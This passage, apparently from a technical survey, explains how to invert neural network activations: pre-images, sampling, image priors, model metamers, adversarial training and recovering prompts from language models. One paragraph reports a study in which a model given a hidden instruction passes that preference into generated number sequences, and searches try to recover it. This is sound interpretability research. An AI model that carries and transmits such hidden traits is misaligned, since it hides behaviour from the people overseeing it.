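for every pair of inputs. If x and x′ both fit h to within a distance ε, their activations are at most 2ε apart, so the inputs are at most 2ε/C apart. C depends on the smallest singular value among the possible sets of active weights and can be tiny. A proof that a layer is one-to-one is therefore little help in choosing between inputs unless it comes with a useful value of C.

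### Mapping the alternatives

The easiest way to find other fitting inputs is to repeat the descent from many random starts. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the differences between such results to study what information a network discards. But the spread of the results depends on the spread of the starts. If the two starting numbers for the adding unit are independent with standard deviation 1, each final number has a standard deviation of 0.71. If the starts are ten times as spread out, it is 7.1. The pre-image is the same infinite line in both cases, so the spread of the results doesn't measure how far the alternatives extend.

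A more systematic method is to follow the ignored directions from point to point, which traces a curve of inputs with the same output. In *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, Benfenati and Marta (2021) measure the length of a small input change by how much it changes the output, so a change in an ignored direction has length zero. If the output space has ordinary distances, these directions are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ with eigenvalue zero. The paper concentrates on smooth networks with one fewer output than inputs, where there is typically one such direction at each point. According to the companion paper, *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022), all the same-output curves through an input together make up the set of inputs equivalent to it.

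With thousands of ignored directions, the experimenter has to choose where to go. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, do this by picking a second image and moving towards it while keeping a classifier's confidence in the original class high. At each step they remove the part of the move that lies along the gradient of the classification loss. To keep a whole layer's activation unchanged instead, the step from x towards a chosen input x_goal would be

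Δx = η(I − J⁺J)(x_goal − x)

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J and η sets the step length. For the adding unit, a walk from (1.5, 1.5) towards (4, 0) ends at (3.5, −0.5), the closest input to (4, 0) that still gives 3.

When f is curved, each step drifts slightly off the pre-image. Suppose a unit computes x₁² + x₂² and the walk starts at (3, 4), where the activation is 25. A step of length 0.5 in the ignored direction leads to (2.6, 4.3), where the activation is 25.25. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore add a small correction at each step to restore the classifier's confidence, and stop if the confidence falls too far. For a whole layer, a few steps of ordinary descent on L would correct the drift. In their experiments, an image classifier kept predicting "goose" throughout a walk that ended at a picture people see as a Scottish terrier. They held only one confidence value steady,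 a far weaker condition than matching every unit of a hidden layer.

Such a walk can test a specific detail. If it can remove an object from the recovered picture without raising the loss by more than the noise allows, then the activation does not establish that the object was there. But the walk explores only inputs connected to its starting point. If f(x) = x², a walk from 1 will never reach −1, so the method still needs walks from several starting points.

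Sampling also shows how probable the alternatives are. Finnegan and Song (2017), in *Maximum entropy methods for extracting the learned features of deep neural networks*, used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits inputs in proportion to chosen probabilities. They studied networks that classify DNA sequences and sampled sequences x from

p(x) ∝ q(x) exp(−β d(f(x₀), f(x)))

where x₀ is a known sequence, q gives the background frequencies of the four DNA letters, and d measures the distance between activations in the last hidden layer. The number β controls how closely the activations must match. Among all distributions with a given average distance from the target activation, this one differs least from the background.

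Their chain starts at x₀ and repeatedly proposes changing one randomly chosen letter. If all four letters are equally common in the background, it accepts a change that brings the activation closer to the target, and accepts one that moves it Δd farther away with probability exp(−βΔd). The letters that hardly change across the samples are the ones that matter to the activation.

Finnegan and Song checked this on 30 small networks trained on two-letter sequences. The networks had learned to choose class 1 if exactly one of two conditions held: the first letter was A or T, or the second was G. In almost every network, the samples for the sequence GG showed that it was similar to CG, as the rule implies. Sampling is slow, though. For sequences of 101 letters, running 100 chains of 30,000 proposals each took about three minutes per sequence.

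Their distance gives more weight to units that have more influence on the predicted class, and their target is noise-free. For a noisy response with Gaussian noise, the natural choice is to sample from the probability of x given h, which is proportional to p(x) exp(−L(x)/σ²). If the inputs are continuous, the chain can use the gradient:

x ← x − (ε²/2) ∇[L(x)/σ² − log p(x)] + ε ξ

Here ε is a small step size and ξ is a fresh random Gaussian vector at each step. This is gradient descent with enough added randomness to keep exploring. An accept-or-reject test like Finnegan and Song's can correct the error from the finite step size.

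Without a prior, the chain for the adding unit would wander endlessly along the infinite line. Suppose each input number has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and that σ = 0.3. Before the measurement, the sum and the difference of the two numbers both have a standard deviation of 2.83. After it, the sum is 2.97 ± 0.30, but the difference is still 0 ± 2.83. Comparing the samples with the prior shows what the activation contributed. A chain can also get stuck in one part of a pre-image that has several separate parts, so it is safer to run several chains from different starting points.

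A trained generator can produce alternatives much faster. The experimenter trains it on pairs of inputs and activations to generate varied inputs for a given activation, then runs each sample through the real network and rejects those whose activation is too far from h. InversionView does this for language models. Rejecting samples can't recover alternatives the generator never produced, so even if every accepted sample shows a dog, other kinds of input may also fit. A decoder trained to minimise squared error can't replace the generator, because it returns only the average of the inputs that fit. Dosovitskiy and Brox used the blur in that average to measure how much the inputs differ.

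### A penalty is a prior

To choose one input deliberately, the experimenter adds a penalty R(x) to the error and minimises

½‖f(x) − h‖² + λR(x)

The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. Under Gaussian noise, Bayes' rule gives the negative log-probability of x given h as

½‖f(x) − h‖²/σ² − log p(x) + constant

Multiplying by σ² gives the penalised error, with λR(x) = −σ² log p(x) apart from a constant. The search therefore returns the most probable input if the penalty matches the actual distribution of inputs. For example, if the input numbers are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ², then R(x) = ½‖x‖² and λ = σ²/τ². The prior should count more when the noise is strong and less when inputs vary widely.

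In practice, nobody knows the true distribution of natural images, and most image penalties are rough substitutes for it. Their weights then need another justification, and the noise level can provide one. At the true input, the residual is the noise itself, whose squared length is about Dσ² for a layer of D units. A closer fit reproduces some of the noise, while a looser one may discard part of the signal. The experimenter can start with a large λ and lower it until

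‖h − f(x̂)‖² ≈ Dσ²

This rule is called the discrepancy principle. For the adding unit, the penalty ½‖x‖² gives x̂ = (u, u) with u = 3/(2 + λ). If σ = 0.3, setting λ = 0.22 leaves a residual of 0.3 and gives x̂ = (1.35, 1.35). With correlated or unequal noise, the weighted squared residual (h − f(x̂))ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − f(x̂)) should equal D instead.

The prior can still be wrong when the rule sets its strength. In the three-unit network with true input (1, 2) and noisy response (1.3, 1.7, 3.3), the noise has a squared length of 0.27. A weight of 0.42 on the same penalty leaves a residual with that squared length, but it moves the estimate from (1.4, 1.8) to (1.26, 1.54), which is further from the true input. The penalty pulled both numbers towards zero, but the second was already too small.

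In wide layers, choosing the penalty weight by aiming for a squared residual of Dσ² requires a very accurate estimate of σ. In the first convolutional layer of VGG19, changing the input can reproduce at most 4.7 per cent of independent noise, so the squared residual is at least about 0.953Dσ² even without a penalty. An experimenter who underestimated σ by 2.5 per cent would set a target of 0.951Dσ², which no weight could reach. In such layers it is safer to add noise to the activations of known inputs and choose the weight that recovers those inputs best.

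### Priors for images

Mahendran and Vedaldi combine two penalties, one on the size of pixel values and one on differences between neighbouring pixels. They measure pixel values from the average colour and penalise their size with

R_size(x) = (1/N) Σ_p (‖x_p‖/B)⁶

where x_p holds the three colour values of pixel p, N is the number of pixels, and B = 80 is a typical length of x_p. Because of the sixth power, a pixel at half the typical length costs 1/64 as much as a typical one, and a pixel at twice that length costs 64 times as much. The penalty therefore has little effect on ordinary pixels but strongly discourages extreme ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi also set a hard limit at 2B. The limit alone was not enough, because many pixels then ended up at extreme values.

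The other penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below:

R_TV(x) = (1/(N Vᵝ)) Σ ((x_right − x)² + (x_below − x)²)^(β/2)

The sum runs over all pixels and colour channels, and V is a typical size for the differences. With β = 1, a rise in brightness of 10 along a row adds the same penalty whether it happens in one jump or in ten steps of 1. With β = 2, the single jump is penalised ten times as much as the gradual rise, so the image comes out blurrier. Mahendran and Vedaldi nevertheless usually chose β = 2, because β = 1 produced isolated spikes at the points where the layer samples the image. These spikes add little penalty under β = 1 because their boundaries are short.

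They minimise R_size + R_TV + C‖f(x) − h‖²/‖h‖². In the notation above, λ = ‖h‖²/(2C), so a larger C means a weaker prior. For AlexNet they chose C = 300 in the early layers and reduced it to 1 in the last ones. Their targets were clean activations, so they had no noise level to match, and these values may not suit a noisy response.

Jitter shifts the image by a small random amount before each forward pass. Mahendran and Vedaldi limit the shift to less than about a quarter of the layer's stride, the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer. If S shifts the image at random and f̄ is the average activation over the shifts, the expected error is

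E‖f(Sx) − h‖² = ‖f̄ − h‖² + E‖f(Sx) − f̄‖²

The last term penalizes images whose activation changes when they move slightly, which discourages patterns that fit the target only at one exact alignment with the layer's sampling grid. Jitter also changes the fit, because it matches the average activation, instead of f(x), to the target. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore turn it off for the last 50 steps.

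The deep image prior of Ulyanov and colleagues has no penalty term. A convolutional network g with random initial weights θ turns a fixed random array z into an image, and the search adjusts the weights instead of the pixels:

minimise ½‖f(g_θ(z)) − h‖² over θ, then set x̂ = g_θ(z)

Their usual network has about two million weights, 13 times the number of values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and it can fit almost any image eventually. It acts as a prior because gradient descent on the weights reaches natural-looking images much sooner than random speckle, so the search has to stop early. When Ulyanov and colleagues restored a picture damaged by JPEG compression, the search had recovered most of the picture without the damage after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 steps it had reproduced the damage as well. If the strength of the noise in the response is known, the discrepancy principle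 can be used to end the search when the squared residual falls to Dσ². *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* compares untrained networks to older methods based on sparsity, since both rely on broad properties of images, such as smoothness, instead of examples.

A pretrained generative model makes much stronger assumptions. *Algorithmic Guarantees for Inverse Imaging with Untrained Network Priors* (2019) contrasts it with the untrained kind. The weights of a trained generator G stay fixed, and the search adjusts the code z from which G makes an image:

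minimise ½‖f(G(z)) − h‖² + ½σ²‖z‖² over z, then set x̂ = G(z)

Many generators draw their codes z from a standard Gaussian distribution, whose negative log-probability is ½‖z‖² plus a constant. Under Gaussian noise with variance σ², this makes σ² the correct penalty weight λ.

A generator can remove the ambiguity completely. Suppose the second number was twice the first in every training example for the adding unit, so G(z) = (z, 2z). With h = 3 and negligible noise, the only solution is z = 1, and the search returns (1, 2). If the true input was (2, 1), the search still returns (1, 2), with no residual.

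### Separating the prior's detail from the activation's

A stronger prior makes the recovered picture look more natural, but it also makes it easier to mistake what the prior added for information in the activation. Dosovitskiy and Brox, for example, trained decoders to recover colour photographs from image features computed on greyscale copies. The decoders often coloured sky, grass and trees correctly, although the features contained no colour measurements. They left some areas grey and occasionally produced a wrong colour. The correct colours came from associations in the training photographs, such as the one between grassy texture and green. The features were evidence for green only because of that association, and they would have been identical for blue grass of the same brightness.

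The same decoders recovered overall brightness, which was surprising because HOG features are normalised for contrast. A small constant in the normalisation might have let some brightness information through, so Dosovitskiy and Brox multiplied the input image by 10 or by 0.1. The reconstruction hardly changed. They concluded that the decoder was not using that information, and suggested that it inferred brightness from the pattern of edges and the content of the scene.

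One control is to repeat the inversion with several priors. Ulyanov and colleagues inverted the same AlexNet layers with the deep image prior, total variation and a trained decoder. A detail that appears with only one of them probably comes from that prior. A detail that appears with all three is weaker evidence about the original, since all three favour smooth images and could produce a smooth area where the original had fine texture.

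Without a prior, the search has no explicit preference among the inputs that fit, but the starting point and optimiser still influence which one it finds. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that as they weakened the prior, random fine detail took over and the picture became harder to recognise. If this detail varies with the starting point, averaging the results from many starts will reduce it. For a linear map, plain gradient descent from starts that average zero gives results whose average is close to the smallest input that fits. For a nonlinear map, the average may not fit, so its activation needs checking.

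The experimenter can also test one detail by editing it in x̂ and recomputing the loss. If turning green grass grey raises L by much less than σ², the activation barely constrains the colour. A large rise is harder to interpret, because a small adjustment elsewhere might cancel it. To check, the experimenter can continue the search from the edited image with the edited part held fixed.

The most direct control is to run the same search, with the same prior, on an activation that lacks the information in question. To check for colour, the experimenter can compute activations for a known photograph of grass and a greyscale copy, add equally strong noise to both, and invert them. If the grass is equally green in both results, the green in the first is no evidence that the activation held colour. Onoo and colleagues similarly used pixel-only runs to measure how much the deep image prior could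 do without VGG19.

When the true input is unknown, the experimenter can replace h with the average activation over many inputs, or take each unit's value from a different, randomly chosen response. Either replacement removes most of what is specific to h, so details that still appear probably come from the prior. However, these artificial targets may be far from anything the network can produce, and that alone may make the search return a poor image. Drawing samples from the prior with no target avoids this problem. In the example with G(z) = (z, 2z), the second number in every such sample is twice the first, so the same ratio in x̂ is not evidence about the input.

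## What images recovered from vision networks show

Comparing many images that fit the same activation provides evidence about a layer, while a single recovered image reveals little. If twenty searches all return a flamingo, facing left in some images and right in others, the activation does not determine which way the bird faces, but it probably does determine that the image contains a flamingo.

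The conclusion about direction is safer than the one about the flamingo, because two fitting images in which the bird faces opposite ways are enough to establish it, however the search found them. Finding a flamingo in every recovered image doesn't prove that every fitting image contains one, since the searches may share a prior or may all miss some part of the pre-image. A layer can also preserve a property only partly, for example by limiting the bird to the left half of the picture without fixing its exact position.

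A network may not use all the information that a layer holds. Suppose one unit in a layer measures an object's shape and another measures its colour, but the output multiplies the colour by zero. Inversion recovers both properties, even though the network's answer depends only on shape. To find out whether a network uses colour, an experimenter has to change the colour in the activation and see whether the output changes.

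### Twenty layers of AlexNet

Mahendran and Vedaldi applied this reasoning to AlexNet in their first paper on inversion. They counted every convolution, rectification, pooling and normalisation step as a layer, for a total of 20. At each layer, they inverted the activations of 100 ImageNet photographs and expressed the remaining error as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two test photographs. An error of 100 per cent would mean the recovered image matched the target no better than an unrelated photograph.

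| Layer | Units | Error with the weakest prior | Error with the prior chosen for that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 290,400 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| conv2 | 186,624 | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| conv3 | 64,896 | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| conv4 | 64,896 | 14.9% | 13.3% |
| conv5 | 43,264 | 12.6% | 25.7% |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 12.4% | 18.6% |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 12.8% | 17.1% |
| fc8 | 1,000 | 5.3% | 8.5% |

The error does not rise steadily with depth. The last layer, which holds the 1,000 class scores, is the easiest to match, although its images look least like the originals. The search can adjust 154,587 pixel values to match those 1,000 scores, so a great many images match them. The error therefore measures how well the search worked and is a poor guide to how much information the layer has discarded.

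The recovered images changed gradually with depth. Those from the first few layers were almost copies of the photographs, and those from all the convolutional layers were photographically faithful, though increasingly fuzzy in the deeper ones. Images from the fully connected layers, fc6 to fc8, contained rearranged parts that resembled those of the original. For a photograph of a flamingo, the deepest layers gave several birds or parts of birds at different positions and sizes. Every layer also kept distinctive features of an abstract pattern that belonged to none of ImageNet's classes, so even the class scores contained more than an object's identity.

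Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted parts of layers. When they matched only a central 5-by-5 block of positions, the recovered detail sometimes filled a much smaller area of the image than those units are connected to. AlexNet's early layers have two separate groups of channels. Inverting one group alone recovered coarse colour and inverting the other recovered fine brightness detail, although the training did not specify this division.

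Weakening the prior produced unnatural images whose activations still matched their targets very accurately, a result that started a long dispute. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that such networks have "strong non-natural confounders", meaning unnatural images that produce nearly the same activation as a photograph.

### Why a decoder recovers colours that a search loses

Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted the same network with trained decoders and reached a different conclusion about its deepest layers. Their decoders returned blurry images with the right colours and objects in roughly the right places, even from the class probabilities. Mahendran and Vedaldi's images from these layers were sharper, but the colours and positions were wrong.

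The methods disagree because a search minimises the error in the activation, while a decoder learns to minimise the error in the image. Suppose a layer has two units with activations 10s and 0.1c, where s describes shape, c describes colour, and both lie between −1 and 1. The largest possible change of colour moves the activation by only 0.2, so a search that stops with an activation error of 0.5 may return any colour. A decoder can learn to multiply the second unit by 10 and recover the colour exactly.

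The images also differ in sharpness because a decoder returns the average of the images that fit the activation, while a search returns one of them. Sharp detail in an image found by search may therefore be arbitrary.

A decoder can fill in colours from associations, as Dosovitskiy and Brox's did for features computed from greyscale images. For AlexNet, they changed the hue of a red apple in a photograph to green and to blue, and computed the last layer's activation for each version. Their decoder reproduced the colours accurately from these activations. It is unlikely to have relied on associations, because apples are not usually blue.

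They then decoded the same activations twice more, once with the five largest class scores set to zero and once with all the other scores set to zero. The reconstruction depended little on the top five scores and mostly on the rest, while the predicted class depends on which score is the largest. Most of the recoverable picture was therefore in scores that the network's answer hardly reflects. Colour did matter to the answer, since changing the apple's hue affected the classification.

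To estimate how much detail AlexNet had lost because of its training, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the network and the decoder together to reproduce images. They could then reconstruct images almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer. Errors from deeper layers also fell sharply, although reconstructions from the fully connected layers were still somewhat blurry. These layers can hold much more of the image than they do after training on classification.

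### Comparing encoders by their reconstructions

In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025), Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues compared differently trained image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into features for other systems such as vision-language models. They trained a separate decoder for each encoder on about 115,000 photographs. The decoders had the same design and training data, so differences between their reconstructions should come mostly from the encoders.

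Allakhverdov and colleagues mainly compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, which share an architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images with texts, while SigLIP2 was also trained to caption images, predict masked content, and learn from its own outputs (self-distillation). To score a reconstruction, they fed it and the original photograph to a third network and measured how similar the two outputs were. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher at all four image sizes from 224 to 512 pixels, and the largest p-value across 16 significance tests was about 0.0002.

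The result supports the idea that training on image-based tasks preserves more of the image, but it does not isolate the cause, because SigLIP was trained only on English texts and SigLIP2 on texts in many languages. One of the two scoring networks was itself a SigLIP2 model, though its scores agreed with those of the other, a CLIP model. A poor reconstruction also does not prove that the information is gone, because a decoder of limited size may fail to extract information that an encoder stores in a complicated form.

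Allakhverdov and colleagues also changed the features directly. They took 1,024 photographs, swapped the red and blue channels in a copy of each, and computed one orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that turned the original features into those of the copies. When they applied this matrix to the features of new photographs, the decoded images were nearly identical to those decoded from colour-swapped photographs, so the features encode colour consistently across photographs. Showing that a vision-language model uses this information would require giving it the altered features and asking about the colours.

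### Matches that people cannot recognise

Decoders and image priors make recovered images look more natural. Feather and colleagues left priors out of their main experiments because they wanted to know whether networks discard the same information as people. If a network is a good model of human recognition, an image that matches a photograph's activation should look to people like the same kind of object.

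In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather and colleagues started each search from white noise and kept only the model metamers that passed their tests for a close match at the chosen layer and an unchanged label. Later layers receive only the matched layer's output, so their activations also match closely. Participants saw each image briefly and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time.

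The experiments covered ten image classifiers, with 21 or 22 participants for each set of five. People recognised metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell with depth and was close to chance at the last stages. The networks still classified the same images as accurately as photographs. For late layers, the participants' answers had no reliable structure, so they were not consistently mistaking one object for a similar one. Two speech-recognition networks gave the same result in a test with 793 possible words. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that metamers from networks that process graphs similarly drifted away from the original with depth.

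Feather and colleagues ruled out several explanations for why metamers from a network's last stages are hard to recognise. The metamers were just as hard to recognise when the network was trained without labels, or when it was trained on images with altered textures so that it relied more on shape. Adding a smoothness prior to the search made the images somewhat more recognisable, but still much less so than photographs.

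Other networks also failed to recognise most metamers generated from the late layers of a standard ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Across many networks and layers, other networks could classify largely the same metamers as people could. Feather and colleagues concluded that much of what a network discards is peculiar to that network and isn't required by the task. They could not run the reverse test, since nobody has enough access to a human visual system to generate its metamers. People might have peculiarities of their own, but some changes to a network greatly reduced the effect, which suggests that a recognition system need not have them to this degree.

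### The effect of adversarial training

Adversarial training was the most effective of those changes. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that is too small for people to notice but makes a network mislabel it. Each step of adversarial training searches for such perturbations and trains the network to label the images correctly despite them.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, inverted the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and of a normally trained one. They started from photographs unrelated to the target and used no prior. With the standard network, the result often still looked like the starting photograph, even though its activation nearly matched the target's. With the adversarially trained network, the result looked like the target regardless of the starting photograph. Searches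 from random noise also worked, including for kinds of objects absent from the training data.

Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph. A short move was enough to come close to the target's activation in the standard network, but the adversarially trained network required a move far longer than any perturbation used in training. The training had therefore changed more than the network's response to tiny disturbances.

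Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training also made metamers easier for people to recognise, though those from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit. Resistance to adversarial perturbations is probably not the whole explanation, because among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (r = 0.31, p = 0.099).

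Training a network with noise does not guarantee that its inversions will look natural. One study compared two modified versions of AlexNet. The first had filters that reduce aliasing, the false patterns that arise when a network samples an image too coarsely. The second began with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex and had noise added to their responses during training. The two resisted adversarial perturbations equally well, but the first had much more recognisable metamers.

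### Matching several networks, and searching without gradients

If the unrecognisable part of a metamer reflects the peculiarities of one network, matching several networks at once should remove much of it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running the search for ten steps on one network, then ten on the next, and so on for 4,000 rounds. In an image that matches the targets for all the networks, a detail that only one network discards can no longer vary freely, because the other networks constrain it.

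About 25 networks not used in the search then classified the resulting images. On average, they recognised 48 per cent of the images from early layers, 55 per cent from middle layers and 42 per cent from late layers. In most earlier experiments, the figure for late layers was below 20 per cent. Sets of convolutional networks worked well, but sets of standard vision transformers produced images that were neither natural nor recognisable. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified.

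The improvement for late layers supports Feather and colleagues' explanation. The low figure for early layers suggests a problem with the search, because a single network's early layers usually yield near copies of the original. The networks may have required conflicting changes to the image, or the search may have stopped too soon. The study also measured recognition by the accuracy of other networks, which predicts human recognition well but does not replace a test with people.

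Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for a different kind of invariance. Their method keeps the response of one output unit, such as the one for "cup", close to its response to a reference image, while pushing the activation of an earlier layer, or the pixels, as far from the reference as possible. A pretrained generator makes the images from codes of 4,096 numbers. An evolutionary algorithm proposes 50 images at a time and builds the next batch from the best of them. The method needs no derivatives, so it could also work on a real neuron.

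In a test with 12 categories, 25 people recognised the images found for an adversarially trained ResNet50 more easily than those found for a standard one. This advantage shrank as the method changed deeper layers. Images for the adversarially trained network were easiest to recognise when the method changed the pixels and hardest when it changed a late layer. Images for the standard network were easiest to recognise when the method changed the late layer, which is the opposite of the usual result for metamers.

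Tausani and colleagues also generated metamers for the same photographs and gave both kinds of image to 12 other networks, six standard and six adversarially trained. The table shows the results for the late layer. The last column is the distance between the image's activation and the original's, divided by the average distance between two photographs of the same category.

| Network and method | Recognition by standard networks | Recognition by adversarially trained networks | Relative distance from the original's activation |
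|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, metamers | 31% | 12% | 0.93 |
| Standard, one output unit held | 78% | 64% | 2.23 |
| Adversarially trained, metamers | 99% | 99% | 0.03 |
| Adversarially trained, one output unit held | 72% | 89% | 1.70 |

The opposite trends are compatible because the methods hold different things constant. A metamer has to reproduce a whole layer's activation, while Tausani and colleagues' images only have to roughly preserve one unit's response, which fell by 34 per cent on average in one set of runs. Images that move the late layer's activation far from the original are not metamers at that layer. The generator also matters. The images lacked the high-frequency patterns typical of standard networks, which Tausani and colleagues attribute to the generator's strong bias toward natural images.

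### Does an unrecognisable match describe the network or the search?

The metamer experiments can be read as showing what networks discard, or as showing that gradient descent without a prior finds unnatural inputs in the pre-image, which tell us little about how a network treats photographs. Both readings are right, because what a network discards and how it treats photographs are separate questions.

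If the match is accurate, the network produces nearly the same activation for a photograph and for an image that people cannot recognise, regardless of how the search found that image. Feather and colleagues report correlations close to 1 between metamers' activations and their targets, and the remaining variation did not predict how well people recognised the images.

The distances in Tausani and colleagues' comparison suggest a poorer match. Their late metamers for the standard network were 93 per cent as far from the original's activation as another photograph of the same category would be, so the low recognition of these images could partly reflect failed searches. However, a poor match does not always make an image unrecognisable. Metamers from a middle layer of the same network were 66 per cent as far away, yet standard networks still recognised 94 per cent of them. Experiments of this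 kind should report the remaining distance alongside the recognition rate, since a correlation can be high even when the activation has the wrong overall size.

The images look like noise largely because the searches started from noise, and a search can match the network's activations while leaving much of its starting image in place. Engstrom and colleagues started their searches on a standard network from a photograph and ended with something like that photograph, while Feather and colleagues started from white noise and ended with something like noise. Feather and colleagues also tried other ways of running the search, which changed the look of the metamers somewhat but left them just as hard to recognise.

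None of these experiments measures how common unrecognisable matches are. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search does not sample the pre-image evenly, and that this could exaggerate differences between networks. Sampling it evenly would still hardly favour natural images, because the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, so at least 148,480 independent directions of change in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels do not affect it.

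Adversarial training cannot reduce the number of ignored directions below that minimum, yet it greatly changes the recovered images. It must therefore alter which directions the network ignores, how far an image can move along them, or where the descent leads. A direct test would be to start from a good inversion of an adversarially trained network and move the image towards noise while keeping its activation fixed. If the image became unrecognisable, the network would have the same kind of confounders as a standard one, and ordinary descent would just be less likely to find them.

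An unrecognisable match also doesn't show what the layer holds about photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered colour and rough position from AlexNet's last layers, where searches without a prior return noise. Both results can be true because an enormous number of images fit the activation, most of them meaningless, but the natural photographs among them may form a fairly narrow set. To learn what a layer retains about photographs, an experimenter should use a decoder or a prior, with controls for what the prior adds. The unnatural images matter when comparing a network with human vision or judging how easily an attacker could fool it, and a prior would hide them.

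### From clean targets to noisy ones

The searches in these studies tried to match noise-free activations, except for some that used artificial mixtures of two clean ones. The main conclusions about what layers discard also apply to noisy targets, because a property that doesn't affect the clean activation can't be determined from a noisy one either. Conclusions about what layers hold need more care. In the two-unit example with activations 10s for shape and 0.1c for colour, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts the estimated shape by about 0.01 but the estimated colour by about 1, which is half its range. A decoder trained on such noisy activations would learn to limit its error by returning colours close to grey. Recovering colour accurately from a clean activation is therefore no evidence that it could be recovered from a noisy one.

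Dosovitskiy and Brox disturbed some activations before decoding them. In one test they replaced every nonzero activation with the same positive value, which kept only the pattern of active and silent units. The reconstructions from fc6 and fc7 hardly changed. Setting a random half of the units to zero did more damage. When they combined this kind of removal with the first disturbance, removing the weaker half of the units did much less harm than removing a random half. This suggests that multiplicative noise, which leaves silent units silent, would harm a decoder's images less than additive noise strong enough to make silent units look active. The decoders were trained only on clean activations, so training them on disturbed ones might change the result.

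Mixtures of two images' activations, like noisy activations, are not produced by any known image. When Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded mixtures from the fifth convolutional layer, they saw one picture laid over the other. Mixtures from fc6 gave images that changed smoothly from one into the other. Engstrom and colleagues used gradient descent to obtain plausible intermediate images from an adversarially trained network. These results show that inversion can turn some artificial changes of activation into changes people can see and describe, although moving from one image's activation towards another's is much more orderly than adding random noise.

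Engstrom and colleagues' experiments also suggest which networks suit that purpose. In a standard network, an imperceptible change to the image can move the last hidden layer's activation a long way, so the image that reproduces a noisy activation without added noise might look exactly like the true input or the starting image. In an adversarially trained network, a large change in activation requires a visible change to the image. Noise that the search can reproduce should therefore show up as altered content, and in such a narrow layer this may be most of the noise.

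If a search on a late layer's noisy activation returns an unrecognisable image, the noise may not be the cause, because a search on the clean activation often returns an unrecognisable image too. To compare the two results, both searches should start from the same image. Otherwise, in a standard network, much of the difference between the results would be speckle left over from the different starting images.

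## Recovering text from a language model's activations

A language model's input consists of tokens, and unlike the brightness of a pixel, a token cannot change by a small amount. There are no intermediate values between "cat" and "dog", so the error has no derivative with respect to the choice of token. However, the network's first step replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2 model), and everything after that step is differentiable. A search can therefore adjust the embedding by gradient descent and then round the result to the token with the nearest embedding.

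The search can instead adjust token probabilities, as Onoo and colleagues did in their noise tests on language models. At each position, the network then receives the average of all token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities.

With both methods, the search may end at an input that no text can produce, such as a point halfway between "cat" and "dog".

### A close match that rounds to the wrong word

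Suppose each embedding e has two numbers, "the" is (1, 0), "of" is (1.1, 1), and the layer computes f(e) = (e₁, 0.1e₂). The true token is "the", so the target activation is (1, 0). Starting from (0, 1) with a step size of 1, descent corrects the first number in one step but removes only 1 per cent of the remaining error in the second number at each step. After 50 steps the embedding is (1, 0.61), and the loss has fallen from 0.505 to 0.002. But the nearest token is "of", which is 0.41 away, while "the" is 0.61 away.

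About 20 more steps would fix this mistake, but noise can make it permanent. If the noisy response is (1, 0.06), the search converges to (1, 0.6), which reproduces that response exactly but still rounds to "of". The response is closer to the activation of the right word, "the" (0.06 away), than to that of "of" (0.11 away). Rounding an embedding goes wrong here because inversion amplifies noise along input directions that only weakly affect the activations. Running each candidate word through the network and comparing activations avoids that amplification.

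Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found that a search can partly fit its target without recovering readable text. Their target was a model's output instead of a hidden activation. They gave the model a hidden instruction to love a certain animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and searched for a prompt that made those sequences probable. The loss was 0.523 with no prompt and 0.410 with the true prompt. Two searches over relaxed tokens reached 0.452 and 0.461, more than halfway to the true prompt's loss, but both returned gibberish. Each search was run 20 times, and no run named the animal.

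Hu and colleagues had more success when they optimised a continuous prompt, asked the same model to put it into words, and kept the wordings that fitted best. This method named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, with an average loss of 0.437. The loss improved much less than the text did, so for a loose target like this one, the loss is a poor guide to whether the words are right.

A preference for natural text may matter less when the target contains more information. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reconstructs prompts from a model's outputs by searching over tokens, and reports that a penalty on improbable text had very little effect on its success.

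### Why exact activations identify one prompt

If a layer has fewer units than an image has pixel values, some small changes to the image must leave the layer's activations unchanged. This argument does not apply to text, because the number of prompts up to a given length is finite. To keep prompts distinguishable, the layer only has to map each one to a different point, and even a single continuous number can take enough values for that.

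Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, with probability one, different prompts produce different last-token activations in a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for models that generate text. In this design, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The theorem assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution and that training consists of a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

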